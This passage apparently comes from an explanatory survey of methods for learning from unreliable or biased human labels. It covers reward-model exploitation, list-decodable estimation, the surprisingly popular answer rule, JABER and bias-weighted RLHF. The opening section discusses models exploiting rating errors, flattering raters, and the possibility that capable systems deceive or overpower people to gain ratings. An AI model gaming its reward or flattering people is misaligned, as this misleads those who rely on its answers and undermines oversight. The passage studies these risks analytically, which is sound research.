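The experiments settle the dispute only for learning from fixed data. Given enough labels, networks average out errors they cannot predict, but they can also learn predictable errors, especially those that are easy to describe. How much harm this does depends on how strongly training or a later search optimizes the learned reward.

The formula for an ideally trained model quantifies Simplicia's argument about the penalty for straying. Suppose a rating error makes one kind of bad answer score 3 points above every other answer. Training at strength κ then multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by e^(3κ).

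| Optimization strength κ | Bad answer starts at 1 in 10 | Bad answer starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 14% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 77% |

When optimization is weak, the penalty suppresses strange exploits that the starting model almost never produces. It does little against common habits such as flattery, which would explain why a model might flatter its raters but not threaten them. As optimization gets stronger, the rare exploits take over too. The arithmetic experiments are consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage from a trigger word depended on its advantage in reward multiplied by how often the model used it at the start.

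These experiments show models exploiting scoring errors in narrow tasks, where the worst outcome is a useless answer. They do not test Yudkowsky's claim that maximizing human ratings would be fatal. Whether more capable systems would deceive or overpower people to get higher ratings depends on the goals training gives them and the actions available to them. Tyre and Wentworth's disagreement about simple rules learned early in training concerns those goals, and test-set accuracy cannot resolve it.

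## Recovering the truth when most answers are wrong

Once half the data are bad, a robust estimator can no longer guarantee an estimate near the truth. Some methods get past this limit by giving several candidate estimates, or by using information that the collected answers lack.

### A short list and a few trusted readings

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied data in which only a fraction α is good and the rest can be anything. They asked whether an algorithm could produce a short list of answers with at least one close to the truth, which is called list-decodable learning.

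Suppose α is 0.3, so only three of ten readings of the 50-gram object are good. The analyst does not know which three, but knows that good readings lie within 0.25 grams of the true weight. The readings are:

49.9, 50.0, 50.2, 53.0, 53.1, 53.2, 56.9, 57.0, 57.2, 61.0

The mean is 54.15 and the median 53.15, both more than 3 grams too high. The analyst can instead build a list:

1. Find a group of at least three readings that span no more than 0.5 grams.
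2. Add the midpoint of the group to the list and set its readings aside.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

The list is 50.05, 53.1 and 57.05. It cannot contain more than three candidates, because each one uses up at least three of the ten readings. One candidate must also lie within 0.5 grams of the truth. The search ends only when no group remains, and the three good readings would still form a group if the analyst had set none of them aside. At least one good reading must therefore belong to a group already found, and that reading is within 0.25 grams of both the true weight and the group's midpoint.

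An adversary can place bad readings close to the good ones, but this moves the nearest candidate only slightly. Bad readings farther away form groups of their own, which add candidates without removing the good one.

The ten readings alone cannot show which candidate is right, because the three groups look equally convincing. Charikar and colleagues therefore also studied the semi-verified model, in which the analyst has a few extra observations that are certain to be good. If a scale known to be accurate gives 49.8 grams, the analyst picks the candidate 50.05. Choosing among m candidates takes roughly log(m) verified observations, so choosing among eight takes about three times as many as choosing between two.

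In this example the trusted reading is nearly as accurate as the candidate it selects, so the other ten readings add little. Those other readings matter more when each observation has many coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, as in the earlier example, a single verified observation would typically lie about 32 from the true centre. Charikar and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose best candidate has an error of at most an unspecified constant times √(log(2/α)/α), however many coordinates there are. For α = 0.3 the square root is 2.5. The verified observation is too noisy to be a good estimate, but it can still be used to choose among the candidates.

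Later work reduced the error for bell-curve data. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed in 2018 that a list of about 1/α candidates can achieve an error of order √log(1/α). The 2025 paper proves that a longer list can contain a candidate within any smaller distance ε of the truth, but the length it guarantees is

exp(C log²(1/α)/ε²)

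where C is a constant. Halving ε multiplies the exponent by four. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) adds that the unavoidable error often grows without limit as α approaches zero.

*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) suggests using these methods for crowdsourcing in which most respondents are unreliable or malicious. For a single comparison between two answers, the list would contain both, but it becomes useful when the same raters judge many comparisons. Suppose 30 of 100 raters judge by accuracy, 40 favour a confident tone and 30 click at random. Over 1,000 comparisons, the accurate raters form a recognisable group, and a few expert-checked comparisons would identify it.

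The method needs a lower limit on α, the fraction of the data that is good, and a limit on how widely the good data spread. It also needs some trusted data to narrow the list to a single answer. If every rater favours a confident tone, α is zero and the list need not contain anything close to the truth. If the experts who provide the trusted data share that preference, using their data to choose from the list will lead to the wrong candidate.

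### Answers that are more popular than predicted

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania wrongly say yes. They know it is a large, historic city in the state, and only a minority know the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose also asking each person what percentage of other people will say yes. Their rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

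Two possible worlds illustrate the idea. In one, Philadelphia is the capital, and 90 percent of people say it is. In the other, the actual world, it is not the capital, but 60 percent still say it is. People know both percentages but not which world they are in, so they predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 percent. The actual yes vote is 60 percent, below the average prediction, so the correct answer, "no", is more popular than predicted.

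Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions that produce the same votes and the same confidence but have opposite answers. The second is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and the correct answer is yes.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" being right, from common knowledge | 58% | 33% |
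| "Yes" votes if "yes" is right | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if "no" is right | 67% | 17% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

An analyst who saw only the votes and the confidence could not tell the two questions apart, however many people answered. The predictions solve this identification problem.

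In the proof that the rule works, people vote for an answer when their evidence favours it, so an answer gets more votes in a world where it is right than in one where it is wrong. Each person predicts an answer's vote share by averaging its shares in the two worlds, weighted by how likely they think each world is. The average prediction for the right answer is therefore lower than its actual share, unless everyone is certain of the truth.

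This argument assumes a very large sample of people who know how the vote would split in each world, draw sensible conclusions from their evidence, and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. The rule still works under some departures from these assumptions, such as when people predict the vote only for the world they think more likely.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21 percent fewer errors than majority vote overall, and 48 percent fewer on the capitals. On 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

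The art prices show how a majority vote can exaggerate a bias that most individuals share. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional had allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted the same fact many times. The new rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50 to about 25 percent.

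The improvement on general knowledge was only 14 percent. For 81 percent of those questions, the average prediction was between 40 and 60 percent, so the rule had little opportunity to overturn the majority. In an MIT news article about the research, the economist Aurelien Baillon described the extreme case, in which people have no idea what others think and guess at random. The predictions then average 50 percent, and the rule gives the same answer as majority vote.

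In the flattery example, the result depends on what raters predict about each other. Suppose 70 of 100 raters think a flattering wrong answer is the more accurate one. If those 70 predict that 85 percent of raters will choose it, and the other 30 predict 65 percent, the average prediction is 79 percent. Only 70 percent actually choose it, so the candid answer is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. If everyone predicts 65 percent, the method selects the flattering answer, because more raters choose it than predicted.

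The first case is plausible when the minority have spotted an error and realise that most people will miss it. In the second, raters underestimate how persuasive the flattering answer is, so the rule wrongly selects it. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, which may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading. They also warn that someone could promote an answer by dishonestly predicting few votes for it, and suggest paying people in a way that rewards honest predictions.

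### When a second opinion adds nothing

Companies often check a doubtful label by asking more people or AI models about it. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when these checkers share a bias. Its procedure, also called JABER, estimates both the chance that a label is right and the chance that the checkers agree because of a shared bias.

It distinguishes two ways of getting more evidence. A check asks another rater whether the current label is right, while a fresh label comes from a rater who answers the original question again. In the model, the probability that a rater supports the current label is

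σ(w + d) if the label is right

σ(−w + d) if it is wrong

Here σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model, w measures how well raters can recognise the right answer, and d measures how strongly the bias favours the current label. When the bias is present, it affects every rater who looks at that item; otherwise d is zero. The table uses values from one of the paper's examples, with w = 1 and d = 2 for checks, and w = 1.2 and d = 0.8 for fresh labels.

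| Explanation | A check supports the label | A fresh label agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, no bias | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong label, bias | 73% | 40% |
| Wrong label, no bias | 27% | 23% |
| Right label, bias | 95% | 88% |

Suppose the label is wrong and the bias is present. A company that ignores the bias treats each supporting check as independent evidence and multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Each opposing check divides the odds by the same factor. If the odds start even and 15 of 20 checks support the label, the company's final odds are about 22,000 to one in favour of the wrong label.

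More checks make this worse. Whenever d is larger than w, more than half of the checks support the wrong label in the long run, so the surplus of supporting checks grows without limit and the calculated probability that the wrong label is correct approaches 1.

JABER avoids this false certainty by considering all four explanations. Suppose the label initially has a 50 percent chance of being right and the bias a 25 percent chance of being present. A right label without bias is then three times as likely as a wrong label with bias. Both explanations predict 73 percent support, so checks cannot change that ratio. They gradually rule out the other two explanations, and the probability that the label is right settles at 75 percent.

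A fresh label can help distinguish the two remaining explanations, because it agrees with the current label 77 percent of the time under one and 40 percent under the other. Agreement raises the probability that the current label is right from 75 to 85 percent, and disagreement lowers it to 54 percent.

This works because the bias is weaker, relative to the raters' accuracy, for fresh labels than for checks. If d were 2.4 for fresh labels, they would agree 77 percent of the time under both explanations and be as useless as checks. So asking a model with the same bias to the same degree for a new answer does not help.

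Even when checks differ slightly between the two explanations, progress can be very slow. If d is 2.2 instead of 2, it takes roughly 250 checks on average to change the odds by a factor of 2.7.

JABER also has to track how the two uncertainties are connected. Suppose the label is 50 percent likely to be right and the bias is 50 percent likely to be present. If the label is almost certainly either right without bias or wrong with bias, a check gives the company no information and a fresh label is the better choice. If it is almost certainly either right with bias or wrong without it, a check is very informative, because it is 95 percent likely to support the label in the first case and 27 percent likely in the second. At each step JABER compares the expected costs of accepting the label, collecting more evidence, sending the item to an arbitrator and leaving it unresolved.

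The measured gains are modest. In simulations where JABER was given all the probabilities, its expected loss was on average 4.65 percent lower than that of a version that tracked the two uncertainties separately. The loss combines the cost of evidence with penalties for wrong or unresolved labels.

Yang and colleagues also tested real language models on 40 factual claims from the FEVER data set. They gave eight of the claims wrong initial labels, and gave the models that did the checks and supplied fresh labels a potentially misleading background account. JABER and the version that tracked the uncertainties separately both got every final label right. JABER's loss was only 2.67 percent lower, because it used 36 checks and the other version used 58. The version that ignored shared bias made one error, which more than doubled its loss. A fixed order of checks and fresh labels, chosen in advance,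 did exactly as well as JABER. With smaller penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER's loss was 19 percent higher than that of the separate-tracking version.

One claim in the test denied that *The Hobbit* came out on 21 September 1937. The claim is false, and its initial label was correct. The background account gave the date as 22 September, and a check and a fresh label both matched that date. JABER now held the wrong label and gave it a 76 percent chance of being right. Because of the remaining doubt, it sent the claim to an arbitrator, a different model that looked up the evidence without seeing the misleading account. The arbitrator restored the correct label.

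JABER therefore depends on having a source of evidence that the bias affects less, and on knowing how much less. Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities for the FEVER test from a small trusted sample of 16 other claims with known answers. Sometimes modelling cannot make checks informative. In an adversarial part of LLMBar, a collection of comparisons with human preferences as the reference, AI judges supported wrong initial choices 68.5 percent of the time and right ones 68.8 percent of the time. Accepting the first label there cost less than paying for more checks.

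### Giving less weight to labels that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply a similar idea while training a reward model. They give each label its own value of β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann model of choice. A label for answer A over answer B then has probability

σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

A label with β near zero has almost no effect on training. To set β, a language model acting as judge estimates a score D between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and

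β = σ(k(θ − D))

In the main experiment k is 30 and θ is 0.4, so β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. This comes close to deleting every label the judge flags as suspicious.

The method can overturn a majority without reversing any labels. Suppose three biased labels favour answer B and one unbiased label favours answer A. Training puts A ahead if the biased labels' average β is less than a third of the unbiased label's β. With five biased labels, the average must be less than a fifth of the unbiased label's β.

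The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to reveal cognitive biases. One such bias leads people to think that a woman interested in social justice is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than simply a bank teller. The researchers reduced each question to a choice between an unbiased answer and a biased one. They generated the labels themselves, so the experiment did not measure how often real raters make such errors. Before training, Mistral-7B, a small open language model, chose the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time. The table shows how often it did so after training.

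| Biased labels per unbiased label | Fixed β = 1 | β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as β = 1. A fixed value applies equally to biased and unbiased labels, so the model still learns from the biased majority, and training amplifies that majority until almost all of the model's answers are biased.

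The decisive information comes from the judge, another version of Mistral-7B, which saw both answers and picked the more biased one. It was not trained on the correct answers, but the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to adjust it, reversing its scores for any type it consistently got wrong. They also chose k and θ by testing how well different values separated biased from unbiased labels on questions with known answers.

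After these adjustments, the judge correctly identified the more biased answer in 82 percent of validation pairs. A developer who ignored the raters and always took the answer the judge considered less biased would therefore have been right about 82 percent of the time on similar questions, compared with 67.6 percent for the trained model. The experiment shows that a fairly good judge can protect training from a biased majority, but not that the method recovers much information from the raters' own labels.

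The judge could share the raters' errors. Horter and colleagues note that language models pick up cognitive biases from human text and feedback. They expect models to be better at recognising these biases than at avoiding them, because training text describes the biases. That is plausible for biases covered in textbooks, but less so for a factual error that most people miss.

For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, training with variable β raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types on which the judge was less than 55 percent accurate, the gain was 1 point or less.

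A judge that shared the raters' bias could do more harm than one that guessed. It would give high values of β to the biased labels and low values to the few correct ones, which would give the wrong majority even more influence. Reversing the judge's scores corrects this only for types of bias that someone has already identified and collected examples of.

Horter and colleagues tested how well the method tolerates a poor judge by adding random noise to the judge's scores. As the judge's accuracy fell from 83 to 57 percent, correct verdicts still changed the weights more, on average, than wrong ones. But random noise is unrelated to the raters' mistakes, so this test does not measure the effect of a judge that makes the same mistakes as the raters.
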